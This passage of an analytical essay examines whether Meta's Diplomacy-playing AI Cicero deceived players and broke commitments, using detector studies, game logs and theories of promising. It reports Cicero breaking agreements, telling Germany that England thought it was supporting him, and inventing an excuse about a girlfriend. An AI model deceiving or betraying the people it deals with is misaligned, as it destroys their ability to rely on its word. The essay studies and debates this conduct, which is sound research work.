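The 24 games produced 27,665 messages, too many to check by hand, so the researchers trained a program called a parser to turn each message into a diagram of its meaning, called an abstract meaning representation (AMR). If England tells Germany that it will support a move into Sweden, the diagram should show who is supporting whom and where, so that another program can look for the matching order.

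The researchers graded the parser with SMATCH, which measures from 0 to 100 how much its diagrams overlap with those drawn by human annotators. A standard parser scored 22.8 on Diplomacy messages. Training on messages from human games raised the score to 61.9. It rose to 66.6 after the researchers gave the parser each message's sender and recipient and replaced pronouns and abbreviations with full names, so even the final version made many errors.

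With the parser's output, the researchers could apply a simple definition of a broken commitment:

BC(a, A) = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 otherwise

Here a is an order that a player says they will give, or agrees to give when someone else proposes it, and A is the set of orders the player finally submits. The player has broken a commitment if a is not in A.

The definition doesn't depend on why a player broke an agreement. In the paper's example, Germany agrees to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark instead to defend against France and doesn't tell England. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* accepts that Germany may not have intended to deceive but still counts this as deception, because England might have acted on the agreement. As written, the formula would count the change as deception even if Germany had warned England in time.

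Because Cicero replans so often, this definition measures how often its statements turned out false, whatever the reason. That is useful to a partner deciding whether to rely on Cicero, but the count can't test Lewis's claim, which was about intentional betrayal.

### The results

The table shows the main counts. "Successful persuasion" is the share of persuasion attempts that worked, and a dash means the researchers did not have the data or did not report it.

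| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Marked as lies by sender | Suspected by recipient | Successful persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | – | 1,005 (14.4%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.57%) | – | – | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 | – | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 | 162 (7.1%) | 21.1% |

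Cicero broke its word to people about half as often per message as people broke theirs to one another. The paper concludes that humans are more deceptive than Cicero.

That conclusion depends on dividing by the number of messages, and each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages a game, compared with 107 for each person. The rows for "Cicero to people" and "people to Cicero" cover the same pairs of players. In those pairs, Cicero broke 53 commitments and people broke 63, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two rates is due to Cicero sending people 35% more messages than they sent it. A person playing alongside Cicero could therefore expect it to break about as many commitments to them in a game as they broke to it.

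The share of promises each side broke would be a more useful measure, but the paper doesn't report how many messages contained a promise. The 0.76% figure is a share of Cicero's messages, so it doesn't mean that Cicero kept more than 99% of its promises. If one in ten of its messages committed it to an order (an invented figure), it would have broken about 7.6% of its commitments.

### How far to trust the detector

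To check the detector, the researchers had experts examine 4,792 of the messages. The detector flagged 39 as broken commitments, and the experts agreed with 20 of these, a precision of 0.51. The experts found 28 broken commitments in all, so the detector caught 71% of them.

The detector flagged 39 messages when the experts found only 28, so the rates in the table are probably somewhat too high. The comparison between people and Cicero still holds if the errors are equally common for both. But the paper doesn't give separate error rates, and they may differ. When a player accepted a proposal with a short reply such as "Sure", the parser sometimes produced a made-up move, and the detector then flagged the player for not making it. Cicero had a rule against sending several short messages in a row, so this error may have raised the human rates more than Cicero's.

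Conditional promises also caused errors. In one exchange, Turkey asks Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agrees if Serbia is dislodged. The parser interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia, so the detector recorded a broken commitment when Italy didn't move there.

What the detector misses matters more for judging Cicero. It checks for particular orders, so it misses broken promises of alliance. In one of the paper's examples, a human playing Italy falsely tells Cicero, which is playing Turkey, that they are open to working together against Austria. The detector also looks back only one message, so it misses agreements that players reach over a longer conversation. In another example, France and Germany agree to keep their armies out of the region between them, but Germany moves into Ruhr.

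Players often care most about truces and alliances, which Cicero's design is least able to make it keep because they extend over several turns. The table gives little evidence of how often Cicero broke them.

### Lies, suspicions and changes of mind

People marked 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%) as lies. Cicero's team, posting as MetaAI_Official in its online question session, had said that many players lie but the best lie very rarely, because lying destroys trust. The figure doesn't contradict this, since it covers players of every level and most of the lies were told to Cicero.

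The paper reports that, of all the messages people sent, 3.7% were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people. These figures exaggerate the difference because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. About 5.3% of their messages to Cicero were lies, compared with about 2.0% of their messages to each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* suggests that people lied to Cicero more often because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

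For people, lying and breaking a commitment overlapped little. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent in four of the games and judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies. For example, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Some of these players may have marked their messages carelessly, but the paper's explanation is that people sometimes make a promise honestly and later decide to break it. If so, many human promises fail in the same way as Cicero's.

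The experts also recognised only three of the 75 messages that the senders had marked as lies. Many of the others were presumably lies about relationships or third players, which don't show up in anyone's orders.

There is no matching column for Cicero because a program can't report whether it was lying. The researchers logged Cicero's intents but used them to measure persuasion. Comparing the intent behind each message with its words and with the final orders would separate messages that were false when Cicero sent them from those that became false later. The paper doesn't report this comparison, which would be the most direct test of Lewis's claim.

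People suspected Cicero's messages of being lies twice as often as they suspected other people's. This is poor evidence that Cicero was less honest, because people were bad at spotting lies. They correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that people told one another, and the same number of random accusations would have caught about three.

The players' suspicion probably had more to do with whether they thought they were talking to an AI. By the end of a game, they could usually tell which powers were Cicero, with an average F-score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed bots and false accusations, where 1 is perfect). In the survey afterwards, players agreed that the AI players communicated transparently in 17% of the 42 responses, and that the human players did in 45%. Cicero's statements about its moves may have been about as reliable as a person's, but players trusted them less.

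This may also help explain why people followed each other's suggestions more often than Cicero's. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient submitted an order that the sender had suggested and the recipient hadn't been planning before the talks. By this measure, people persuaded other people 21.1% of the time, and Cicero persuaded people 10.9% of the time. The measure also counts cases where the recipient changed their orders for some other reason, but that applies to both groups. The comparison doesn't show whether Cicero's arguments were worse or whether people discounted advice from a bot.

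### The case from Meta's own game records

*AI Deception*, a 2023 survey, draws examples of broken promises and lies from the records of Cicero's games and calls Cicero "an expert liar". The journal *Patterns* published a version in May 2024. The survey's lead author, Peter Park, said in a statement quoted in Live Science's *'Master of deception'* that Meta had "failed to train its AI to win honestly".

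Its main example comes from Game 438141, in which Cicero played France. After discussing an invasion of the North Sea with Germany, Cicero promised to defend England there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes another line from Cicero's messages to Germany: "England thinks I'm supporting him".

*AI Deception* argues that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it had arranged the attack before it made the promise. The order of the messages looks bad, but it doesn't show what Cicero's plan was when it wrote to England. Cicero could have planned to help Germany, switched to helping England, and then switched back. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this is technically possible, and notes that Cicero opened by asking Germany which of them should advance. But it calls this explanation an absurd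 way to think about deception, and argues that what matters is whether the messages and moves together mislead and harm another player.

A simpler explanation than a change of plan is that the promise never had a plan behind it. Intents can't represent conditional promises, so the dialogue model could have made this one only because people in France's position often do.

The line about what England thinks shows that the dialogue model could describe the trick, but not that the planner had set it up. The dialogue model reads all of Cicero's conversations, including the one with England, and it had learned from thousands of games in which people boast to one partner about fooling another. An intent doesn't represent what another player believes.

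The logs could still show planned deceit, most clearly if Cicero's intent when it messaged England already included orders to help Germany take the North Sea. The evidence would be more damning if the value filter had also ranked the reassurance highly because England was then likely to leave the sea unguarded. Even then, the filter would only have made the reassurance more likely to be sent, because it removes the worst candidate messages and doesn't pick the best. *AI Deception* reports the messages but not the intents behind them, so its charge of premeditation is plausible but unproven.

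The other broken agreements are easier to explain, because they covered future turns, which Cicero planned afresh when they came. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England that both would keep their units out of a demilitarised zone, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite an earlier non-aggression agreement. To show that Cicero had planned either betrayal in advance, one would need an intent from the time of the agreement that already included the attack.

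When Russia asked Cicero why it had attacked, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria. *AI Deception* presents this as Cicero explaining its deception. The planner may have predicted a Russian attack, but the dialogue model receives the planned orders without the reasons for them, so it could only write the kind of excuse a person might give. The reply therefore doesn't show why Cicero attacked, whether readers take it as an admission or a defence.

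The survey's last example is Cicero's excuse about being on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false when Cicero sent it, so replanning can't explain it, but imitation of human small talk can. *AI Deception* suggests that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. That is possible, but the lie was planned deceit only if some part of the system chose the message for that effect, and no part modelled whether players thought Cicero was human.

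### What the examples can support

*AI Deception* also says that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" when they no longer served its goals. That is a claim about frequency, which a handful of chosen examples can't establish. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in Meta's league. If it broke commitments there at the rate later measured in its messages to people, it would have broken about 40, or one a game. This estimate is rough, because the later games had longer turns and players who knew about the AI. But it shows that a reader of the logs could find plenty of broken promises even if Cicero broke its word no more often than the people it played.

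In an online summary of their survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues write that Meta's claims to have trained Cicero to act honestly "are false", and that Cicero "has learned to systematically deceive other players". The survey's examples refute any claim that Cicero was always honest. The claim that it was "largely honest" is harder to refute, because Meta set no threshold for this in its paper and acknowledged exceptions.

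The word "learned" is also misleading. *AI Deception* places Cicero among systems that learned to deceive through reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats whatever earns a higher score. Cicero's reinforcement learning took place in games without messages, so it could not learn there that lying wins. Its dialogue model did learn from human players who lied, but it was trained to predict their words, whether or not the lies had worked. The value filter came closest to choosing words in order to win, but Meta's researchers designed it.

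This distinction matters less under the survey's broad definition of deception, which includes systems that merely imitate text, so the girlfriend story could count as deception if it belonged to a pattern. But the survey's stronger descriptions, such as "premeditated" and a promise Cicero "never intended to keep", require evidence about Cicero's plans.

### Meta's response and later criticism

When the *Patterns* version appeared, Meta did not dispute the examples. In a statement to Agence France-Presse, printed in the Taipei Times (2024), it called Cicero "purely a research project" whose models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. The statement addressed the worry that a deceptive system might spread, but not whether Cicero was honest. The team's fullest answer to that question is still the one it gave in the 2022 question session,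 that Cicero sometimes changed its mind.

*We need to talk about Cicero* criticises both sides. It agrees that Cicero lied in any sense that mattered to its victims, and it suspects the developers of being wilfully naive for describing broken promises as changes of mind. It offers no direct evidence of what they were thinking, and considers it very unlikely that they had seen all the incidents and decided to leave them out. Meta had also published the transcripts in which the critics found the incidents. *We need to talk about Cicero* also objects that *AI Deception* sets too strict a standard by requiring an honest commitment to be kept whatever happens, since a person may sometimes have a good reason to back out and can give fair warning.

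The commentary also argues that Cicero's success is evidence that a moderate amount of deception helps. This doesn't follow, because Cicero may have won through its tactics and despite its broken promises. Testing the claim would require comparing Cicero with a version that kept its word.

More recent work on detecting deception has moved away from comparing messages with orders. The system in *Should I Trust You?* (2025) estimates what a player stands to lose by accepting a proposal. It could in principle flag an offer like the one to England as risky to trust before anyone has broken a promise, but this wouldn't establish what the sender was planning.

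### How much the talk helped Cicero win

Cicero's broken promises would explain more of its success if it won mainly by talking. Two sets of simulated games, neither with human players, provide evidence on whether it did.

Bakhtin and colleagues placed one version of an agent among six copies of another and ran 280 games for each pairing. The table gives the single agent's average score, where an equal share would be 14.3%. Most margins of error are between one and two percentage points. A dash marks a pairing they did not test.

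| Single agent | Among six imitation agents | Among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | – |
| Cicero, four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| The same, without intents | 52.0% | – |
| Cicero, neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
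| Imitation agent, more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Imitation agent, sending none | 1.1% | – |

Removing the intents did not lower Cicero's score. Taken at face value, this would mean that honesty about its plans gained Cicero nothing.

Bakhtin and colleagues advise against reading it that way, because the imitation agents rewarded the number of messages, whatever their content. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so the agents had learned to treat anyone who wrote to them often as a friend. They therefore couldn't reward honesty or punish a broken promise.

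Ciceros were much harder to persuade. Sending them four times as many messages raised the score by only 1.4 points, close to the margin of error. But a Cicero that took no part in the conversation scored 10.5%, about a quarter less than an equal share. So communication helped among Ciceros, though the test doesn't show whether the benefit came from sending messages or reading them.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports 180 games in which all seven players were Ciceros. In each game, three could communicate and four were silent. The three used ordinary language in a third of the games, could send only messages with information about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old human games in the rest. The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors, to estimate how many supply centres each factor was worth.

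The best form of communication, limited to information about moves, was worth 0.2 centres more than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the middling power, was worth 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The paper concludes that tactics drove Cicero's performance and that its communication made little difference.

The comparison with France is weak evidence about whether communication matters, because the choice of power has a very large effect in Diplomacy. The interval is more informative. The seven players share 34 centres, an average of about 4.9 each, so a benefit of 0.9 centres would be nearly a fifth of a typical player's total. The experiment didn't find a benefit that large, but it doesn't rule one out.

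USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports these experiments as a sign that negotiation plays little part in Cicero's talent. It quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero's talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This overstates the gap between Cicero's messages and its plans, given how Meta's expert raters had judged the messages. The experiments also included no people, so they can't show how much Cicero gained by talking to them. The extra coordinated supports in Meta's league suggest a modest gain.

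The 24 games with people suggest that Cicero could win without much trust. It won 20 of them, which *More Victories, Less Cooperation* takes as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. The result is less lopsided than it sounds, because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would be expected to win about 14 games if all players were equally good. Even so, Cicero averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers. The people knew they were facing an AI and lied to it more than to each other, but most of them still lost. This gives some reason to doubt the suggestion in The Conversation's article that people could beat Cicero once they knew it was honest, although these players may have known only that it was an AI.

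The researchers planned five to ten more games against people in which Cicero could send only information about moves. Those games would be a better test of how much its conversation helps it, though with so few, only a very large effect would be detectable.

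## Whether stating a current plan is a commitment

Suppose Cicero, playing England, tells France that the English army in Ruhr will support a French attack on Munich, and Cicero's current plan does include that order. The message is then a true report of what Cicero intends at the time. A commitment would also make a later departure from the stated action impossible, penalize it, or exclude it from consideration. Economists and philosophers have each proposed ways to distinguish the two. They have also shown that some agreements hold up well without commitment, so the answer for Cicero depends partly on what it has agreed to do.

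### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a classic account of commitment, the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. Refusing to go higher achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which they forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost them $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

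The bet works because the buyer can't undo it and the seller knows about it. A buyer could get the same result by sending an agent who has no authority to pay more and no time to ask for new instructions. In each case the buyer gives up some freedom of choice, or changes what their choices will cost them.

Schelling treats a promise as a commitment to the other party, and says the parties need one "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". Without one, they may be unable to make a deal that both want. For example, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would agree to keep quiet in return. But both know that the prisoner, once free, would have a strong incentive to go to the police.

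Cicero can change its orders until the deadline, whatever it said in its messages, and the rules of Diplomacy don't penalize broken promises. Its messages could therefore commit it only through reputation, which Schelling calls a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. For reputation to work, other people have to learn both what the speaker said and what the speaker did. In Diplomacy everyone sees the orders, but only the sender and recipient see the promise. If the promise is broken, the victim can complain to the other five players, but they can't see the message to check.

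A player who breaks a promise may lose allies for the rest of the game. But this penalty can hold a player to a promise only if the player considers it when choosing a move, and Cicero's planner had no model of reputation.

### What talk can do without commitment

Economists call messages like these cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the term for messages that the sender gives up nothing to send, that bind nobody and that can't be verified, but that may change what the listener believes. Farrell and Rabin argue that such messages still have value, because people act on what they hear, and a speaker who misleads someone with similar goals may suffer from that person's mistake.

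In one example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and their town has three equally good restaurants. Susan says she is going to Eatery 2. Her statement is self-signalling, which means that she wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true. If she were going to Eatery 3, misleading him would leave her eating alone. It is also self-committing, which means that if she thinks Roberto believes her, she has a reason to go to Eatery 2, where she expects to find him. Susan could still go elsewhere, but Roberto can rely on what she said.

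A statement can be self-committing without being self-signalling. The game theorist Robert Aumann based an objection on this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Farrell and Rabin explain the objection with two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch rabbits alone. The table lists the payoff of one hunter, Artemis, first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
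|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she does best by keeping her word, which gets her 9 instead of 8. But if she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then has no competition and gets 8 instead of 7. So she would say the same thing whatever she planned. Aumann argues that Calliope learns nothing from the statement and should ignore it. Calliope has good reason to be careful, because hunting stag is the better choice for her only if she is more than 87.5% sure that Artemis will hunt it too.

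Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the question on 160 people at the University of Manchester. The participants played ten rounds on computers, each against a different opponent. In half the sessions, both players first announced their intended choices and were told they didn't have to stick to them.

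In one game, both players got 1,000 points if they both made the risky choice, but a player who made it alone got nothing. The safe choice earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so a player planning to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading the other. In a second game, the safe choice earned 900 points if the other player took the risk and 700 if not, so a player planning to play safe had the same motive as Artemis to encourage the other to take the risk.

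In the game without that motive, both players announced the risky choice 148 times, and both then made it 137 times, or 93%. In the game with it, both announced the risky choice 130 times, and both then made it only 32 times, or 25%. The risky choice also required slightly more confidence in the other player in the second game, 87.5% compared with 80%, so Aumann's motive may not account for the whole difference. But in the sessions without announcements, people played the two games almost the same way. Talking helped in the second game, as Farrell and Rabin had expected, though much less than in the first.

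Aumann's argument assumes a speaker who will say whatever serves their interests, but Cicero's designers restricted what it could say. If Cicero planned to hunt rabbits, its dialogue model would receive that plan, and the intent correspondence filter would tend to remove a message saying it would hunt the stag. That message is therefore more informative coming from Cicero than from a self-interested stranger.

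The tie between Cicero's messages and its planned moves makes the messages more credible only to a listener who knows how Cicero works. The league players thought they were dealing with a person, so they had no reason to give its statements extra credence. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, players who knew about the AI trusted its messages less than each other's.

### Two deals

Diplomacy players make some agreements that each side will want to carry out and others that each side will be tempted to break. The scores in the examples below are invented.

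In the first example, German armies hold Kiel and Munich. England wants Kiel and France wants Munich, and each needs the other's support to take it. They agree on these orders:

- England: F Den–Kie, A Ruh S A Bur–Mun
- France: A Bur–Mun, A Hol S F Den–Kie

Each player will attack in any case and has to decide whether to give the promised support or use that army for something else. The table shows the expected scores, with England's first.

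| | France gives support | France uses the army elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| England gives support | 20%, 20% | 12%, 18% |
| England uses the army elsewhere | 18%, 12% | 14%, 14% |

If France gives its support, England takes Kiel whether or not it supports France's attack on Munich in return. But if England lets that attack fail, the German army in Munich can attack Kiel on the next turn. That is why keeping the deal is worth 20% to England, compared with 18% for cheating.

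This exchange of supports has the same structure as the stag hunt. England's promise is self-committing, since England would want to keep it if France believed it. But it is not self-signalling, because England would like French support even if it planned to give none. France therefore needs to know whether the promise is sincere, and if it can tell that, a sincere report of England's plan is enough for France to rely on.

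Suppose Cicero, playing England, estimates a 60% chance that France will support the attack on Kiel. Supporting France is then worth 16.8% to Cicero and using the army elsewhere 16.4%, so it plans to give the support and truthfully tells France. France replies that it will do its part, which raises the predicted chance to 90%. The two options are now worth 19.2% and 17.6%, so after replanning, Cicero has a stronger reason to keep its word than it had when it sent the message.

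If the reply is evasive and the chance falls below 50%, the army is worth more elsewhere, and Cicero may withdraw its support without warning. The agreement also depends on the scores, so a good enough offer from Russia for the army in Ruhr could end it.

In the second example, England has a fleet in London and France has one in Brest. London and Brest both border the English Channel, which the two players agree to leave empty. Diplomacy players call such an area a demilitarised zone. If one fleet enters alone, it threatens the other player's coast. If both try to enter, they block each other, and each player wastes a fleet's turn.

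| | France stays out | France enters |
|---|---|---|
| England stays out | 16%, 16% | 11%, 19% |
| England enters | 19%, 11% | 13%, 13% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If France stays out, England gets 19% by entering and 16% by staying out as agreed. If France enters, England gets 13% by entering and 11% by staying out. Farrell and Rabin say that talk alone can't solve such a game. A promise to cooperate is not self-signalling, because each player wants the other to believe it whether or not they intend to keep it. It is also not self-committing, because being believed gives the speaker no reason to carry it out. In this example, being believed even makes cheating more attractive, because England gains three percentage points by entering if it expects France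 to stay out, but two if it expects France to enter.

Cicero's honesty about its plans doesn't help here. Entering is better by at least two points, more than the 1.35-point preference for a stated plan in the earlier example. With similar anchor probabilities, Cicero would therefore plan to enter before it had said anything, and its filters would then tend to remove a promise to stay out. France would get no assurance, and the two players would probably end up with 13% each instead of 16%, losing a deal that both wanted, as the kidnapper and his prisoner did.

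If cheating gained Cicero less, it might make the promise. Suppose entering the Channel were worth 17% if France stayed out and 11.5% if it didn't. Cheating would then never gain more than one point, which Cicero's preference for the usual human move could outweigh. Cicero would plan to stay out and could sincerely tell France so. But if Russia then wrote that it was about to attack the English coast, and holding the Channel became worth two points more to Cicero, Cicero would change its plan, and France would find out when the orders appeared.

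These tables cover a single turn, but real players keep dealing with each other. Farrell and Rabin discuss two firms that would both profit from restricting their output. Each can cooperate until the other cheats, then compete from then on. If the firms care enough about future profits, this rule makes cooperation self-committing. A border agreement in Diplomacy can likewise hold because each side expects years of trouble if it enters.

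Cicero's value function can reflect the usual drawbacks of attacking a neighbour, even though it has no information about any agreement between them. This could discourage Cicero from breaking an agreement, but Bakhtin and colleagues didn't test how much it did. The effect would have weakened towards the end of a league game, since play stopped after 1908 and nobody could retaliate for an attack on the last turn.

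Because of what its detector missed, the counts in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* say more about exchanges of support than about border agreements.

### Intending and promising

Game theory deals with what a speaker will have reason to do when the time comes to act. Philosophers also ask what a speaker owes the listener, and how an intention or a promise should affect later decisions. Their answers about later decisions can be compared with how Cicero's planner works, whether or not a program can owe anyone anything.

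In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle argues that a promise counts as taking on an obligation, and is sincere if the speaker intends to do what they promise. On this account, a player who promises support without intending to give it is insincere but still owes it. Saying "At the moment I'm planning to support you" creates no such obligation, even if the player is sincere.

Searle holds that the obligation comes from a shared practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) groups him with philosophers who think the rules of promising make promises possible, much as the rules of baseball make home runs possible. Cicero learned the language of promising from people. Its messages about its own current orders are mostly sincere, in that they match its plan, but no part of the system records what it has promised to whom.

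Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intending to do something differs from thinking it the best option so far, even when no promise has been made. Someone who intends to take the nine o'clock train stops debating whether to go, turns down invitations that clash with it, and works out how to get to the station. They will reconsider if the line closes, but not whenever a slightly better option comes up. In Bratman's view, people need this stability because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate their later actions with their own plans and with other people.

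At any moment, Cicero has a complete plan, with compatible orders for all its units. But the plan has almost none of the stability that Bratman describes. Any incoming message, however trivial, makes Cicero reconsider the whole plan, and the old plan doesn't rule out new ones that conflict with it. Cicero's partners needed that stability as much as anyone's partners do, because they had to write their orders without seeing Cicero's.

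Joseph Raz described more exactly how a promise should affect later deliberation. He compares promises to decisions, writing that both are ways of "opening up options through closing other options" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They close options through what he calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer 2023) examines how Raz uses this idea to explain the difference between obligations and ordinary reasons.

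Suppose England has promised to support the attack on Munich and then notices that its army in Ruhr could take an undefended Belgium. If the promise is an ordinary reason, England weighs it against the value of Belgium and may decide to take Belgium instead. If the promise is exclusionary, England doesn't consider the value of Belgium, because it promised to ignore gains like that. The promise need not exclude every reason, so England could still withdraw its support if France had already attacked it.

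Cicero's planner scores every action on its list, including those that break a promise. A promise can at most raise the anchor probability of the actions that keep it.

T. M. Scanlon starts from the person who relies on what someone has said. His Principle F, quoted in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies when a speaker deliberately leads a listener to expect the speaker to do something, knows that the listener wants to be assured of it, and means to provide that assurance. Both must also understand that this is happening. The speaker must then do it unless the listener agrees to release them or there is some special justification for not doing it.

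Scanlon has weaker principles for other cases. One, reproduced in Lee's *Scanlon's Principle M*, forbids a speaker from getting people to do something by leading them to expect a favour in return that the speaker does not intend to do, when they would lose significantly by it. Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) point out that only Principle F requires the speaker to perform the action. Under the others, the speaker may instead warn listeners that they are mistaken about the speaker's intentions.

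In the exchange of supports, Cicero would satisfy Principle M because its plan included the English support when it asked for the French support. The principle would be harder to satisfy with a conditional promise, like the one to defend England in the North Sea, because an intent can't represent such a promise. A duty to warn is modest, but Cicero could not reliably meet it because no part of the system checked whether an earlier message needed correcting.

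Scanlon and Schelling also agree that only the person who received a promise can release the speaker from it. Cicero's plans have no such restriction. If Cicero has promised support to France, a message from Russia can lead Cicero to withdraw that support as easily as a message from France can, even if France never knows that Russia wrote.

### The case for calling Cicero committed

Someone who thinks this too harsh could point to the anchor term, which gives some weight to what Cicero has said. In Schelling's terms, that weight is like a very small bet the speaker makes with itself.

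But a partner can't see this bet, and Cicero can't be held to it, because the next message may change the anchor probabilities that set the stake. Cicero also loses none of its score by breaking its word, since the term affects only how it ranks its options. The term is better described as a mild preference for consistency.

A more interesting defence concerns the list of 35 actions. If a promise makes a betrayal unlikely enough under the anchor policy, the betrayal drops off the list before the planner evaluates it. This is close to what Raz had in mind, since Cicero would keep its promise without calculating what it would gain by breaking it.

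How often this happened is unknown, but it was probably a weak safeguard. A betrayal only had to be among the 35 most likely candidates to get a score, and Diplomacy players break their word often enough that the anchor policy would seldom give one a near-zero probability. The list also grew when new messages arrived, so Cicero could add a betrayal it had left out earlier.

A broader argument is that people often cooperate when a purely selfish player would not. Farrell and Rabin mention studies in which people playing the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behaved as if they wanted to cooperate provided the other person did, and they suggest that some people tell the truth despite having a reason to lie. A planner that stays close to human play should show some of the same cooperation and honesty, even without a rule requiring it.

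Cicero probably copied people's habits of following through on announced plans, which may be part of why it broke about as many commitments to people as they broke to it. But those habits depend on the situation. In the Manchester experiment, after both players had announced the risky choice, 96% of individual choices matched the announcement in the game where players had no motive to mislead, compared with just under half in the game where they had one. Those players were anonymous and never met the same opponent twice. Cicero also gave human habits much less weight when choosing its own actions than when predicting other players' actions.

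Another defence is that everybody at the table knows promises don't bind, as the rulebook states, so a player who takes Cicero at its word has accepted the risk. Scanlon's own theory partly supports this, because Principle F applies only if the speaker has good reason to think they have provided assurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his example of a "profligate pal", who has broken so many promises that nobody believes a new one. Under theories that base the obligation on the listener's expectations, he owes nothing unless there is some other basis for the obligation. Many Diplomacy players are in a similar position by the middle of a game.

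This is a good answer to someone who accuses Cicero of wronging its opponents, but it implies that Cicero's statements were not commitments, since it assumes that nobody was entitled to rely on them. Yet players do have to rely on them to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that a promise invites the listener to plan around it as well as believe it. When Cicero tells France that it will support an attack on Munich, it is asking France to rely on that statement and send an army there.

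Finally, people change their minds too, as the human players in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* apparently often did. This is a fair reply for a player who cares only about how likely a partner is to submit a promised order, and the counts give that player little reason to prefer a human partner.

Many human statements in Diplomacy aren't commitments either, but that doesn't show that Cicero's were. Human players can also strengthen a promise in ways Cicero can't. They can repeat it in front of a third player, so that breaking it would lose them two allies, or decide not to reconsider it for the rest of the turn. If Cicero sent the same promise to a third player, that player might well hold Cicero to it, but Cicero's planner would not consider the consequences of breaking it.

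### Whether a data field can be sincere

Calling Cicero's messages sincere assumes that the word can apply to Cicero. In Searle's account, sincerity depends on the speaker's state of mind, but an intent in Cicero is a list of orders that one program passes to another. A strict reader could say that Cicero's messages are neither sincere nor insincere, and that only its developers can be honest or dishonest about what it does.

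A message can still be called a commitment in a weaker sense if it matches the plan the speaker would carry out if nothing changed. A language model on its own can write "I'll support you into Munich" without any plan in the system. Cicero had a plan, and if negotiation had ended as soon as it sent the message, it would have submitted those orders, apart from the occasional mismatch between its separate machines. The list of orders therefore functioned partly like a person's intention, because it shaped both what Cicero said and what it did next. That link matters to a partner who wants to know what the army in Ruhr will do, whether or not anything in the system resembles a mind.

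Even this weak sense of commitment applies to only some of Cicero's messages. The message "You should go to Piedmont" describes a move that would suit Cicero, which may not be the move it expects Italy to make. When Cicero told Italy it would be happy to help in 1902, it had no plan of its own that the message could match or contradict.

Under Bakhtin and colleagues' definition of an intent, Cicero's promise to France also means less than the same words would from a person. It amounts to "If we stopped talking now, I would support you into Munich." Meta's description is similarly modest, saying that the messages inform other players of Cicero's plans and propose actions to them. But the dialogue model learned its English from people, who write "I'll support you" and expect the reader to assume that one more message won't be enough to change their mind.

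A player who read the missing condition into everything Cicero said could still exchange supports with it, because in that case a friendly reply gives Cicero more reason to do its part. But they would be wise to keep a fleet within reach of the Channel.

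## How other Diplomacy agents handle agreements, and what would bind Cicero

Two weeks after Meta announced Cicero, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) described Diplomacy agents that negotiate by exchanging formal contracts instead of natural language. Some of these agents cannot break a contract once they have agreed to it. If they agreed to leave the English Channel empty, for example, they would do so even if moving there would help them.

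### Contracts between programs

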